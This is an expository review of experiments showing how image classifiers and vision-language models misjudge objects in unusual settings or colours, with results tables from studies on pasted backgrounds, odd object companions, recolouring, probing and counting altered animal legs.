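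Combining familiar things can also change how they look. Holding a lamb folds its legs and hides half its body, which no photograph of a lamb in a field would show. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) models a picture as the product of many small causal steps, and proves that a model can handle a new combination only if it has learned each step from some other example. A model could use pictures of a chicken eating rice to learn to recognise a peacock eating rice, and photographs of held dogs to learn how arms change a small animal's outline. The theory also predicts that combinations are easier when their parts affect one another less, so a dyed sheep should be easier than a held lamb, because dye changes the colour but not the outline. If a network calls a clearly visible orange sheep a flower, it has probably not learned to treat colour and shape separately.

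## Controlled experiments that change the surroundings

If a classifier uses an object's surroundings as evidence, changing them should sometimes change the object's label. Shane's photographs could not isolate that effect, but an experiment can keep the object fixed, change what is around it and compare the labels. If nothing else differs between the two pictures, the surroundings must have caused any change in the label.

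Experiments that change an object's surroundings usually change something else too. Pasting a cut-out object into another photograph keeps the object identical, but leaves rough edges and the wrong lighting. Sorting ordinary photographs by their surroundings avoids editing, but the objects also differ. An image generator can draw almost any combination of object and surroundings, though its pictures may have faults that photographs don't.

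### Cut-out objects on other backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection for training and testing image classifiers. They grouped part of it into nine broad categories, such as dog, bird, insect, fish and vehicle, with 450 test pictures each. A program cut the main object out of each picture, and the researchers set the cut-outs on other backgrounds. These are the results for ResNet-50, a standard image network, after training on ordinary photographs of the nine categories:

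| Test picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own category | 89.9% |
| Object on plain black | 84.1% |
| Object on a background from a random category | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from one fixed wrong category | 71.2% |
| Background only, with the object covered up | 43.6% |

Images with backgrounds from the object's own category control for the effects of editing. A fish pasted onto another fish's background has the same rough edges as a fish pasted onto a random background. The difference in accuracy between these two versions, 14.3 percentage points, is therefore a fairer measure of the background's effect than the 20.7-point fall from the original photographs.

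The control mattered even more for a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet. Its accuracy was 96.2% on the originals, 82.3% on matching backgrounds and 76.3% on random backgrounds, so only 6.0 of the 19.9 points lost were due to the change of background category. Across all the networks in the paper, the gap between matching and random backgrounds ranged from 6 to 22 points.

Even this control is imperfect. A fish cut from an underwater photograph has bluish light on it, which suits another underwater background better than a meadow. The lighting therefore probably matches random backgrounds less well, which could make the gap look larger. The cut-outs also sometimes keep small traces of their original background, which could help the network and make the gap look smaller.

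The network scored 43.6% on backgrounds alone, where guessing would score 11%. This result measures the same effect as the example of the sheep on the empty hillside. However, the size of the covered area also hints at the size of the missing object. A network trained only on objects against black still scored about 23% on these pictures, even though it had never seen a real background.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found one that made the classifier return the background's category. A single insect background had this effect on as many as 52% of the non-insect objects. These backgrounds were deliberately chosen to mislead. In the original photographs, the background caused a classifier to get the picture wrong in only about 3% of cases, by the paper's definition.

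The paper also estimates that a classifier needed the background to label about 35% of the photographs correctly. These are the photographs it labelled correctly in their original form but mislabelled when the object was on a random background. The figure is probably too high, because the same classifier's accuracy fell 12 points on matching backgrounds, where only the editing and the particular background had changed.

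Accuracy on plain black backgrounds was lower than on matching backgrounds and higher than on random ones. If black is neutral, this suggests that a matching background helps and a mismatched one hurts, as Bayes' rule would predict. But few photographs have a perfectly black background, so black may cause errors of its own. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), which studies how recognition declines as objects and settings become less related, used black, white and random noise backgrounds for its object-only pictures. This makes it possible to check whether a result depends on which blank background is used.

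Pasted backgrounds also affected CLIP, a model with far more training data. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs to score how well a text fits an image, so it can classify an image by picking the best-fitting label from a list. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested it on Waterbirds, a collection of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. CLIP correctly labelled 88.3% of the waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land. It correctly labelled 99.1% of the landbirds on land and 90.5% of those on water. The birds had cut edges in both settings, so the edges alone cannot explain these differences.

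### An elephant in a living room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph, pasted it at various positions into a photograph of a living room, and ran a leading object detector on the results. The detector missed the elephant in several positions and called it a chair in one. Depending on where the elephant was placed, the detector also stopped reporting a cup or a book, or called a chair a couch.

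To measure the effect on other objects, the researchers moved pasted objects across 29 photographs in steps of five pixels. For each position, they scored how well the detector's boxes matched those it had drawn before the pasting. A score of 1 meant a perfect match, and a lost or renamed object counted as zero. The score was below 0.5 in 20.6% of positions, often because the pasted object was hiding another object. Among positions where it covered none of the other objects, 4.5% scored below 0.5. Neither percentage includes mistakes about the pasted object itself, for which the paper gives examples but no rate.

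This experiment has no equivalent of the matching backgrounds. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that pasting creates a kind of abrupt edge that may never have appeared in the detector's training data. They also copied objects to another place in the same photograph, which keeps the camera and general lighting the same and adds no unfamiliar category, but errors still occurred. In one picture, the detector labelled a copied cow's foot a "remote" when it was near a television. This kind of failure therefore does not require an unfamiliar combination of categories.

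They suspected a more basic cause, which they called feature interference, and illustrated it with a partly visible cat that a detector labelled a zebra. When they blanked out everything outside the cat's bounding box, the detector still labelled it a zebra. When they also blanked out the rest of the box, leaving only the cat, the detector labelled it correctly. Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog".

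Random noise does not usually appear with dogs, so a learned expectation is unlikely to explain that last error. The detector computes its features from whole regions of the picture, so an object's surroundings can disturb those features without being evidence for any particular category. Either problem may explain the elephant result. The background swaps are better evidence for learned expectations, because they could often make the classifier return the category that the background came from.

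### Animals photographed in unusual places

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and Chen (2024) built a test called CounterAnimal from real photographs, which have no cut edges. The photographs come from iNaturalist, an app where people record wildlife. According to *SwordBench* (2026), they removed poor or ambiguous pictures by hand. The test covers 45 kinds of animal, each shown in one group of pictures with a common background and in another with an uncommon one.

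A CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 56.9% of dung beetles on earth and 17.0% of those in a person's hand, the closest parallel in these experiments to the lamb in someone's arms.

Wang and colleagues chose pairs of backgrounds between which a CLIP model's accuracy fell sharply, so the average drop overstates the effect of an arbitrary change of background. The project's website, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, reports that models trained only on ImageNet were more robust than CLIP on these photographs. But because the photographs were selected for CLIP's weaknesses, this comparison will tend to favour models with different weaknesses.

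The animals themselves also differ between the groups. Someone photographing a beetle in their hand probably holds the camera closer and at a different angle than someone photographing one on the ground. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examined which parts of the pictures CLIP used and concluded that many errors on CounterAnimal come from changes in viewpoint and scale, or from confusion between similar species. It introduced another test, COVAR, which systematically varies these factors for each category.

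*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by separating the animal from its background before classifying it. For two of the CLIP models, the gaps of about 10% and 6% hardly changed. If the background had caused those gaps, removing it should have closed them. *Corner Cases* (2025) tested object size separately by pasting objects at different sizes onto misleading backgrounds while keeping the picture size fixed.

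### Familiar objects in odd company

The most thorough recent experiment, by Gairola and colleagues, changed which other objects appeared with an object instead of changing its background. For each object, they used NPMI, a measure of co-occurrence, to rank the other COCO categories from the most to the least usual companion. They counted the top fifth as typical and the bottom fifth as atypical. A photograph of a toaster, for instance, went into the typical set if it contained at least one typical companion and no atypical one. They used the reverse rule for the atypical set.

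Typical photographs were about nine times as common as atypical ones, so the researchers discarded most of them to give each object roughly equal numbers of both. That left 465 typical and 389 atypical photographs, covering 64 kinds of object.

They tested five families of model. Co-DINO is a detector for a fixed list of categories, and Grounding DINO is one that looks for whatever categories a user names. DINOv3 learned its features from unlabelled images, and the researchers trained a final layer on top to name COCO objects. CLIP and its open counterpart OpenCLIP match images with texts. The fifth family was represented by LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model that lists what it sees in words. The gaps on real photographs for the first four were:

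| Model | Typical minus atypical, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Co-DINO, larger version | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO | 6.3 |
| DINOv3 | 8.6 |
| Co-DINO, smaller version | 9.5 |
| CLIP | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP | 11.0 |

The table does not rank the families, because their scores measure different things. The scores for the detectors, CLIP and OpenCLIP are average precision, which depends on whether a model gives correct answers more confidence than wrong ones. DINOv3's score is F1, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of the objects it finds. A label counts towards F1 only if the model scores it at least 0.5, so an odd scene can lower F1 just by making the model less confident.

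The exact size of the gap is also uncertain. Of the 64 kinds of object, 28 have fewer than three atypical photographs. In one version of the smaller Co-DINO, the gap was 4.9 points with the top and bottom tenths, 9.2 points with the top and bottom fifths, and 3.9 points with the top and bottom 30%. If unusual accompanying objects were the only difference between the sets, the tenths should have produced the largest gap. The gap was present at every cut-off, but its size evidently depends on which few hundred photographs the cut-off selects.

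Another check replaced COCO's co-occurrence counts with those from Objects365, a separate collection of 1.7 million training images. This changed which COCO photographs counted as typical. The gaps shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points, but none disappeared. Neither check matched the photographs for object size or clutter.

### Generated scenes with the same number of objects

Real photographs also cannot cover the strangest combinations of objects, and nearly half of all pairs of COCO categories never appear together in the 5,000 photographs of the test collection. Gairola and colleagues therefore generated 5,523 scenes, each with one main object and up to five others. A scene might show a cow with a toilet or a snowboard.

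For each scene, a language model usually planned the layout, and then wrote a caption giving the position of every object. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, drew the scene from the caption. Other programs checked that every intended object was there and rejected scenes with unwanted objects. Of the rendered scenes, 44.6% passed all the checks and the final balancing of the sets.

This design separates the effect of unusual accompanying objects from the effect of clutter, because typical and atypical scenes can have the same number of objects. The table gives the scores for both kinds of scene. In scenes with no accompanying objects, the main object appeared against a natural or an unusual background. The DINOv3 scores are for a fine-tuned version, whose whole network was trained further on COCO.

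| Companions | Co-DINO, smaller (typical / atypical) | Grounding DINO (typical / atypical) | DINOv3, fine-tuned (typical / atypical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 / 87.9 | 94.9 / 95.0 | 91.3 / 92.0 |
| 1 | 90.5 / 87.0 | 95.0 / 94.4 | 91.0 / 79.2 |
| 2 | 87.3 / 79.0 | 93.3 / 89.7 | 89.2 / 64.2 |
| 3 | 86.9 / 78.4 | 92.4 / 88.2 | 88.3 / 54.0 |
| 4 | 85.5 / 77.3 | 90.9 / 87.2 | 88.6 / 48.0 |

Adding four ordinary objects alongside the main one lowered DINOv3's score by less than 3 points, while adding four odd ones lowered it by 44, so clutter alone explains little of the loss. When the main object was alone, an unusual background made almost no difference to the score. The version of DINOv3 with only a new final layer also did worse on unusual backgrounds, by 10.8 points with no added objects and by 37.2 with four.

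The gaps for CLIP and OpenCLIP also grew with every added companion, while Co-DINO's levelled off at about 8 points with two companions. LLaVA-OneVision's gaps were smaller and did not grow, but this may be partly because it was instructed to omit any object it was unsure of. A program then matched its words to COCO's categories. Question-answering tests suit such models better.

Grounding DINO's small gap calls for similar caution because it also helped to select the scenes. The researchers discarded any scene in which it reported an object that nobody had asked for, which would have removed some of the odd scenes where it was most likely to make a mistake.

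### Whether the generated pictures are at fault

An image generator is also trained on photographs, so it might draw a toaster badly when the toaster is next to a giraffe. The classifiers' errors would then be due more to the generator's flaws than to their own.

Gairola and colleagues showed people 100 scenes with a single object against a natural background and 100 where the object appeared with others that never accompany it in COCO's training photographs. The people did not know which kind they were seeing, and listed every object they could identify. They named the main object in 98.3% of the ordinary scenes and 97.3% of the unusual ones. On the same pictures, the fine-tuned DINOv3 fell from 98.0% to 67.0%.

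The odd scenes in this comparison also contained more objects, but the scores above suggest that one or two extra objects alone lower DINOv3's performance very little. In a separate check of 330 scenes, people found typical and atypical pictures about equally realistic and easy to identify.

These checks used an early version of the scenes, which was filtered less strictly than the final one. They rule out faults that would hide an object from a person, but not subtle texture faults that affect only a network. Such faults are a less likely explanation because the same kind of network lost only 3 points on these pictures after extra training on objects shown with others they rarely appear beside. However, that training included scenes from the same generator, so the network could have adapted to the generator's faults.

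The researchers also redrew some of the scenes with a smaller version of Stable Diffusion. With three companions, Co-DINO's gap increased from 7.6 to 10.6 points, while Grounding DINO's decreased from 3.6 to 1.8. Both models still showed a gap with the new generator, but the two generators are closely related and may share faults.

Object size and position were well matched in scenes with companions. The median share of the picture that an object covered differed by less than 0.7 percentage points between typical and atypical scenes, and average positions were nearly identical. Single objects were less well matched. Those on natural backgrounds covered 3 percentage points more of the picture, which might account for part of the 10.8-point gap in the less-trained DINOv3.

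The experiments complement one another, since each controls for something that another leaves open:

| Experiment | Edges, lighting and drawing faults | Size of the object | Number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Edges matched, lighting only partly | Same cut-out | Not controlled |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Not controlled | Same cut-out | One object added |
| Wang and colleagues | No editing | Not controlled | Not controlled |
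| Gairola and colleagues, photographs | No editing | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Gairola and colleagues, generated scenes | Checked with people and a second generator | Matched when there are companions | Matched |

Something other than context could explain any one row, but each row would need a different explanation. Rough edges cannot explain a gap on unedited photographs, nor can differences in object size explain a gap between two copies of the same cut-out.

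### More data or larger models

Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to have smaller background gaps. They also varied the amount of training data for one network by a factor of 16. More data raised its overall accuracy but hardly changed the gap.

An appendix to *Stranger Things* makes the same separation for newer models, using the average gap on generated scenes with up to four companions. OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion image-text pairs, five times as many as CLIP, had a gap of 14.7 points, compared with CLIP's 10.8. Three generations of DINO models, trained on successively larger collections, the last with about 1.7 billion images, had gaps of 19.3, 21.5 and 23.9 points.

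Larger models trained on the same data did better. The gap fell from 16.5 points for the smallest version of OpenCLIP to 11.0 for the largest, though most of the improvement came before the largest version. For DINOv3, it fell from 28.1 to 19.8.

The evidence about data is weaker than these figures suggest, because something other than quantity may have widened the gaps. CLIP and OpenCLIP were trained on different collections, and each generation of DINO also changed the training method. Still, nothing in the results suggests that more photographs of the usual kind would close the gaps. This fits the theory, since a larger collection can have the same skew. Wang and colleagues likewise found that larger models reduced the effect of backgrounds, as did higher-quality training data.

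### When context should change the answer

A classifier can do worse in odd scenes than in ordinary ones without doing anything wrong, because context is useful in most photographs. In the background experiment, ResNet-50 did better with a matching background than with a black one, so ignoring the background would have made it less accurate. When an object is hard to make out, even an ideal classifier makes more mistakes in odd scenes, as in the earlier example of lambs and dogs.

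The test with human viewers helps to distinguish reasonable errors from faults. People named the main object in nearly all of the oddest scenes without boxes or hints, so the object was clear enough to recognise, and its appearance should have counted for more than what was beside it. DINOv3 got about a third of these scenes wrong, so it either hadn't learned enough about how the objects look or gave too much weight to what was beside them.

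## Controlled experiments that change the colour of the object

Experiments on colour test two different abilities. The first is naming an object whose colour is wrong, which a program fails to do when it labels Shane's orange sheep a flower. An orange sheep can stand in an ordinary field with its usual outline and texture, so an odd background need not be the reason for the error. The second is naming the colour in the picture when the object usually has a different one, which a model fails to do when it recognises a blue strawberry but reports that it is red.

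### Naming an object in the wrong colour

Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on other photographs, each shown in its original colours, in grey and in unnatural colours. To make the unnatural version, they displayed each pixel's green value as red, its blue value as green and its red value as blue. This turns a red strawberry blue and its green leaves red, but the outlines and textures remain.

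The fall in accuracy from the original to the grey version measures how much a network loses without colour. Any further fall from the grey to the falsely coloured version measures how much false colours mislead it.

The table gives results for ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on three collections. STL-10 has 10 broad categories, Oxford-IIIT Pets has 37 breeds of cat and dog, and CUB-200 has 200 kinds of bird. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on original, grey and wrongly coloured pictures.

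| Training | STL-10 | Pets | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 70.3 / 64.1 / 52.5 | 68.6 / 47.8 / 31.8 | 61.4 / 12.4 / 6.0 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 88.1 / 80.6 / 73.5 | 88.5 / 72.1 / 61.6 | 77.4 / 31.0 / 17.6 |
| Pretrained, plus random colour changes | 88.0 / 83.3 / 80.9 | 88.2 / 72.9 / 68.2 | 75.1 / 38.9 / 34.1 |
| Pretrained, plus random colour changes and switches, then ordinary photographs | 87.2 / 84.0 / 85.2 | 87.2 / 77.7 / 85.8 | 71.5 / 45.4 / 69.9 |

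For the network trained from scratch, removing colour lowered accuracy on birds by 49 percentage points. False colours lowered it by only 6 more, though there was little accuracy left to lose. On STL-10, removing colour lowered accuracy by 6 points and false colours lowered it by a further 12. The network could usually recognise STL-10's broad categories without colour, but false colours made it more likely to mislabel them.

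Birds may be an extreme case. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, built a system with separate networks for shape, texture and colour. Colour contributed most on the same collection of birds. They also picked 17 ImageNet categories that colour seemed to define. A network recognised 82% of those objects from scrambled pictures that kept the colours but destroyed the shapes. The scrambling also preserves how fine or coarse a pattern is, so colour alone may not account for all of the 82%.

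Singh and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes a network less dependent on colour, but this conclusion depends on how the drop in accuracy is measured. On wrongly coloured birds, the pretrained network kept 23% of its original accuracy, compared with 10% for the network trained from scratch. However, the pretrained network lost slightly more in percentage points, 60 compared with 55.

Randomly changing hue, saturation, contrast and brightness during training nearly doubled accuracy on wrongly coloured birds, from 17.6% to 34.1%, and lowered accuracy on the originals by about 2 points. Randomly swapping the three colour channels as well raised accuracy on the wrongly coloured birds to 69.9%. This second gain is less impressive because the training now included the same kind of recolouring as the test. If the network had learned to ignore colour, it would have done about as well on grey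 birds, but it scored only 45.4% on them. It may have learned to use the contrast between differently coloured patches, whatever the colours were.

These experiments recoloured the whole picture. *The Shape of Events* (2026), which covers networks trained from motion-sensing cameras, does the same by rotating every hue. Switching the red and green values in a photograph of a white sheep on grass would turn the grass red but leave the sheep white, because white has nearly equal amounts of red, green and blue. This is almost the opposite of dyeing the sheep, which would change its colour and leave the grass green. Because the whole picture is recoloured, the falls in accuracy combine the effect of a strangely coloured object with that of a strangely coloured scene.

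### How people cope with wrong colours

People also use colour to recognise objects, but more for some objects than for others. *Color diagnosticity in object recognition* (Tanaka and Presnell, 1999) uses "color diagnosticity" to mean how strongly an object is associated with a particular colour, which is high for a banana and low for a lamp. Tanaka and Presnell predicted that colour would affect recognition more for objects like bananas than for objects like lamps, and their results supported this.

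According to Singh and colleagues, people in that study named objects fastest in their usual colours and slowest in wrong ones, with grey in between. The networks' accuracy mostly followed the same order, but it fell much more than people's accuracy did. A network also takes the same time over every picture, so it cannot make up for a strange colour by processing the picture for longer.

In *The role of color in expert object recognition* (2014), Curran, Tanaka and their co-authors showed expert bird-watchers and novices common birds in natural colours, false colours and grey. Both groups relied on colour to recognise the birds, though it affected them in different ways. Some of the networks' difficulty with recoloured birds may therefore come from the task itself.

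In *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, van Dyck and Gruber (2020) taught 65 people to distinguish seven kinds of monkey, ape and lemur, using 15 photographs of each, and trained three networks on the same photographs. They then tested the people and the networks on new photographs with a strong red, green or blue tint over the whole picture. People's accuracy fell by about 8 points, while the networks' average fell by about 40, from 78% to 38%. GoogLeNet fell from 81% to 52%, AlexNet from 76% to 38%, and ResNet-50 from 76% to 24%. Guessing would score 14%.

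Three networks are a very small sample, and each condition had only 21 pictures. The tinted pictures were different photographs from the untinted ones, so some may have been harder for other reasons. The networks' decline on the tinted pictures was not statistically significant, but with three networks the test could not have reached the usual threshold however large the decline was. Each network did significantly worse than people on the tinted pictures. The networks had an advantage because they had already learned from ImageNet, which includes all seven kinds of animal. Van Dyck and Gruber point out that people may have had an advantage too, since somebody might have seen a painted blue gorilla before, for example.

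### Colour, texture and shape

For several years, research on which features image classifiers use was mostly about texture and shape. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and others reported that networks trained on ImageNet relied more on texture than on shape. The test pictures combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the texture of elephant skin.

Pictures like these force a network to choose between two conflicting cues. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured the effect. They found that convolutional networks such as ResNet relied mainly on local shape, though modern designs and training methods greatly reduced this reliance. Models for medical images depended more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images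 more on texture.

A sheep dyed orange keeps its shape and the texture of its wool. A clear photograph of it should therefore still contain the cue that networks use most, whether that cue is shape or texture.

### Newer models

*COLORBENCH* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether recolouring changes the answers of 32 vision-language models. It used 493 photographs, each with a question whose answer doesn't depend on colour, and nine recoloured versions of each photograph. The recolouring changed the whole picture, the object the question was about or the largest unrelated region. A model passed only if it answered correctly on the original and all nine versions.

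The best model, InternVL2.5-78B, passed on 86.2% of the photographs, and GPT-4o on 46.2%. When the researchers told GPT-4o to think step by step before answering, its score rose to 69.9%. They did not test people on this task.

This measure is strict, because a model that answered correctly for 93% of individual pictures, with its errors scattered at random, would get all ten versions right only 48% of the time. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that colour caused many errors. The questions are about things such as the number and position of objects, so the test is also little guide to whether a model would name a recoloured object correctly. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and those of late 2026 are much more capable.

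King, Aminoff and Leeds laid stripes across the objects in 80 photographs for *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (November 2026). They varied the colour of the stripes, using black, a colour from the object or a colour from the surrounding scene.

People saw each striped picture for 150 milliseconds and judged whether the next picture showed the same kind of object. They were right 87.4% of the time with black stripes, 87.1% with object colours and 85.5% with scene colours. Only the difference between black and scene colours was statistically significant. Older convolutional networks did worst with black stripes and best with scene colours. Most transformers, a newer type of network, did worst with scene colours, as people did, though the differences were small.

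The networks had to choose among 1,000 labels, so their scores can't be compared with people's, but the order of the conditions can. King and colleagues suggest that colours from the scene helped the older networks to classify the object, which would fit the evidence that networks use context. But black stripes also have sharper edges against most objects, and those edges might disrupt a network regardless of what it has learned about colour. The study doesn't test what happens when the object itself has the wrong colour.

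### From an animal to a flower

A fall in accuracy doesn't show which wrong labels a network gives. Every label in the bird collection is a bird, so no recoloured bird could have been labelled a flower. Singh and colleagues also tested CIFAR-100, which has categories for both animals and flowers. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 22.9% with wrong colours for a network trained from scratch, but the paper does not break down the errors, so we can't tell whether any animals were labelled as flowers.

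The closest match is a side experiment by van Dyck and Gruber, who tested the three networks before the extra training on monkeys and apes, when all 1,000 ImageNet labels were still available. The networks often mistook the effects of the editing for features of objects, for example labelling green-tinted pictures "cucumber". In that case, an animal was labelled as a plant that matches the tint. However, the paper doesn't report how often this happened, and the tint covered the whole picture.

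*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports a smaller drop in accuracy. It tested CLIP on pictures of fruit and vegetables in many colours, found by searching the web for phrases such as "purple lemon". CLIP's accuracy was 81.0% on a standard test set and 51.3% on these pictures. For a yellow aubergine, CLIP's answer shifted towards other yellow things, such as a lemon. The paper attributes the whole difference in accuracy to colour, but the two sets of pictures came from different sources, so they may also differ in style, viewpoint and background.

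None of these experiments reproduces the orange sheep. Together they show that a wrong colour can lower accuracy and that the wrong label sometimes matches the colour, but they do not show how often a recoloured animal is labelled a flower. A better test would recolour only the animal, in several different colours, and count every label that the classifier returns. If orange animals were labelled as flowers and green ones as vegetables, the colour would be a much more likely cause than general confusion.

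### Naming the colour when the object suggests another

Pictures suitable for such a test already exist in *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025), which used them to ask about colour. The researchers collected 575 pictures of objects with a well-known colour, on white backgrounds. They then made counterfactual images, in which one familiar fact is false, by recolouring each object while keeping its texture and shading. They asked three vision-language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, about the pictured object ("What color is this strawberry?") and about such objects in general ("What color are most strawberries?").

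| Model | "This", usual colour | "This", wrong colour | "Most", usual colour | "Most", wrong colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

The wrong colour lowered scores by at most about 4 points when the question was about the object in the picture. Most of the remaining errors confused similar colours, such as gold and orange. Scores fell much more when the question was about strawberries in general, because the models often gave the colour in the picture instead of the usual one. The sheep photographs might suggest the opposite error, in which a model gives the usual answer despite what is in the picture, but that was not the main problem in this test. The questions also named the object, so a model could answer "blue" without being able to recognise a blue strawberry.

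An object's usual colour influences answers more when the picture contains little or no colour. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) coloured anywhere from none to all of each object in black-and-white line drawings, then asked five models and 173 people what colour the object in the image was. When the drawing had no colour, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B named one in 15% to 25% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and the people never did. No model named a colour for an uncoloured abstract shape, which has no usual colour.

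When the usual colour filled only 20% of an object, all five models called most of the objects that colour. At 20%, people answered "white" about 70% of the time, whether the colour was usual or unusual. One of the three buttons people chose from was "white", which may have made white seem a more natural answer for an empty outline.

Nemitz and colleagues also asked models and people how much of an object must be a certain colour before it counts as that colour, then checked whether their answers followed the rule they had stated. GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a strong usual colour. It could estimate the coloured share accurately when asked directly, so misjudging that share does not explain this. All five models, but not people, followed their rules less often for objects in their usual colours than for shapes with a similar amount of ink and colour.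 The gap was 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25 to 32 points for the other models.

The two studies are consistent if a model combines evidence roughly as Bayes' rule describes. A solid blue strawberry is strong evidence of blue, so the model's prior expectation that strawberries are red hardly matters. An empty outline of an apple provides almost no evidence of colour, so the prior can lead the model to "red".

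*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) tested three small, older vision-language models on grey pictures of 708 kinds of object, asking for the colour of the object in the image. The expected answer was "gray", but Molmo gave it for only 23.4% of the objects, PaliGemma for 17.3% and mPLUG-Owl for 14.9%.

Some of the other answers had causes other than faulty vision. A person might reasonably call a swan in a black-and-white photograph white, and about a quarter of the objects are normally black or white. The models may also be biased towards certain words. When the researchers asked for the object's typical colour instead, PaliGemma was right 4.1% of the time, so its answers are poor evidence of what it has learned about colour.

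### What a probe adds

A model's answer combines what its image network detected, what its language model predicts and how it tends to phrase replies. A probe examines one stage separately. Researchers run pictures through the unchanged model and record the features at one layer. They then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict something from those features, like the toy classifier with sheep, dogs and flowers. If the probe predicts it correctly on new examples, that layer contains the information in a form that simple arithmetic can extract.

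Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict an object's usual colour from grey pictures. They tested each probe on kinds of object that were not in its training data, so it couldn't rely on memorising that bananas are yellow. Across five image networks, probes on the best layer were 40% to 44% accurate, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common colour. The probes were 33 to 40 percentage points more accurate on colour pictures.

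A further check used greyscale versions of Golovanevsky's recoloured pictures. The probes could still predict the usual colour but not the false one, so the grey versions had kept no trace of the removed colour. The features of a grey banana therefore contain some information about yellow. Part of this information may come from general patterns, such as leafy things usually being green, rather than from knowledge of each object.

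A probe inside PaliGemma's language model predicted objects' usual colours with 43.2% accuracy, although the model's own answers were right only 4.1% of the time. The answers alone therefore understate how much information about usual colours the model contains.

Probes can also test whether a network connects a colour with the right part of the picture, as a system must do to describe an orange sheep on green grass. In *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), probes read the main object's colour most accurately from networks trained with language, and the background's colour most accurately from networks trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

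A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Golovanevsky and colleagues tested more directly whether models use it, by changing the activity inside them. They measured how the activity differed between the "this" and "most" questions, then added that difference at selected layers. When a model had wrongly given the usual colour, pushing it towards the colour in the picture corrected 90% to 94% of the answers. When it had wrongly given the colour in the picture, pushing it towards the usual colour corrected only 46% to 57%.

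The researchers also converted the activity at each layer into the answer that the model would give if it stopped there. When LLaVA-Next was shown a recoloured object and asked what colour such objects usually are, the correct answer often gained strength in the middle and later layers before the colour in the picture overtook it near the end.

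## Tests of current vision-language models on images that defy expectation

Current vision-language models have learned from far more pictures than the programs that mislabelled Shane's sheep, and they could in principle describe a dog with five legs. But they have also learned to expect dogs to have four, so they may still answer "four" when asked how many legs the dog has.

### Counting an extra leg

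Earlier tests found that vision-language models gave the usual answer even when the picture contradicted it, but the questions often stated the false expectation, so the wording might have misled the models. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) used neutral questions instead, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

The tests used seven kinds of picture. Birds had three legs and mammals had five, a three-striped shoe logo had a fourth stripe, flags had an extra or missing star or stripe, chessboards had one piece missing or replaced, and game boards had a row or column too many or too few. The sixth kind was optical illusions, half of them changed so that the well-known answer was wrong, and the seventh was grids in which one cell broke the pattern. Each picture appeared at three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images.

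The researchers tested five leading models of the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All five answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. On the test images they averaged 17% and gave the usual answer 76% of the time. They counted the legs of the altered animals correctly only 2% of the time. The optical illusions raise the overall average because they use yes-or-no questions, on which guessing scores 50%. Without them, the average is 11%.

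The perfect score on unaltered pictures doesn't show that the models can count. A model can get full marks by identifying a dog and answering four, the usual number of legs, without counting the legs in the picture. Some of the altered pictures are also hard for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% under time limits.

Removing the background gave some idea of how much expectation contributed. The researchers cut the animals and logos, which image generators had drawn, out of their surroundings, and used code to remove or change the backgrounds of the flags, boards and grids. These are the average shares of each kind of answer:

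| | Correct | Usual answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With background | 17% | 76% | 7% |
| Background removed | 38% | 35% | 27% |

The familiar background evidently encouraged the usual answer. But only about half of the usual answers that disappeared were replaced by correct ones, and the rest were replaced by different mistakes. Much of the difficulty was therefore in the counting itself.

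### Later models on the same test

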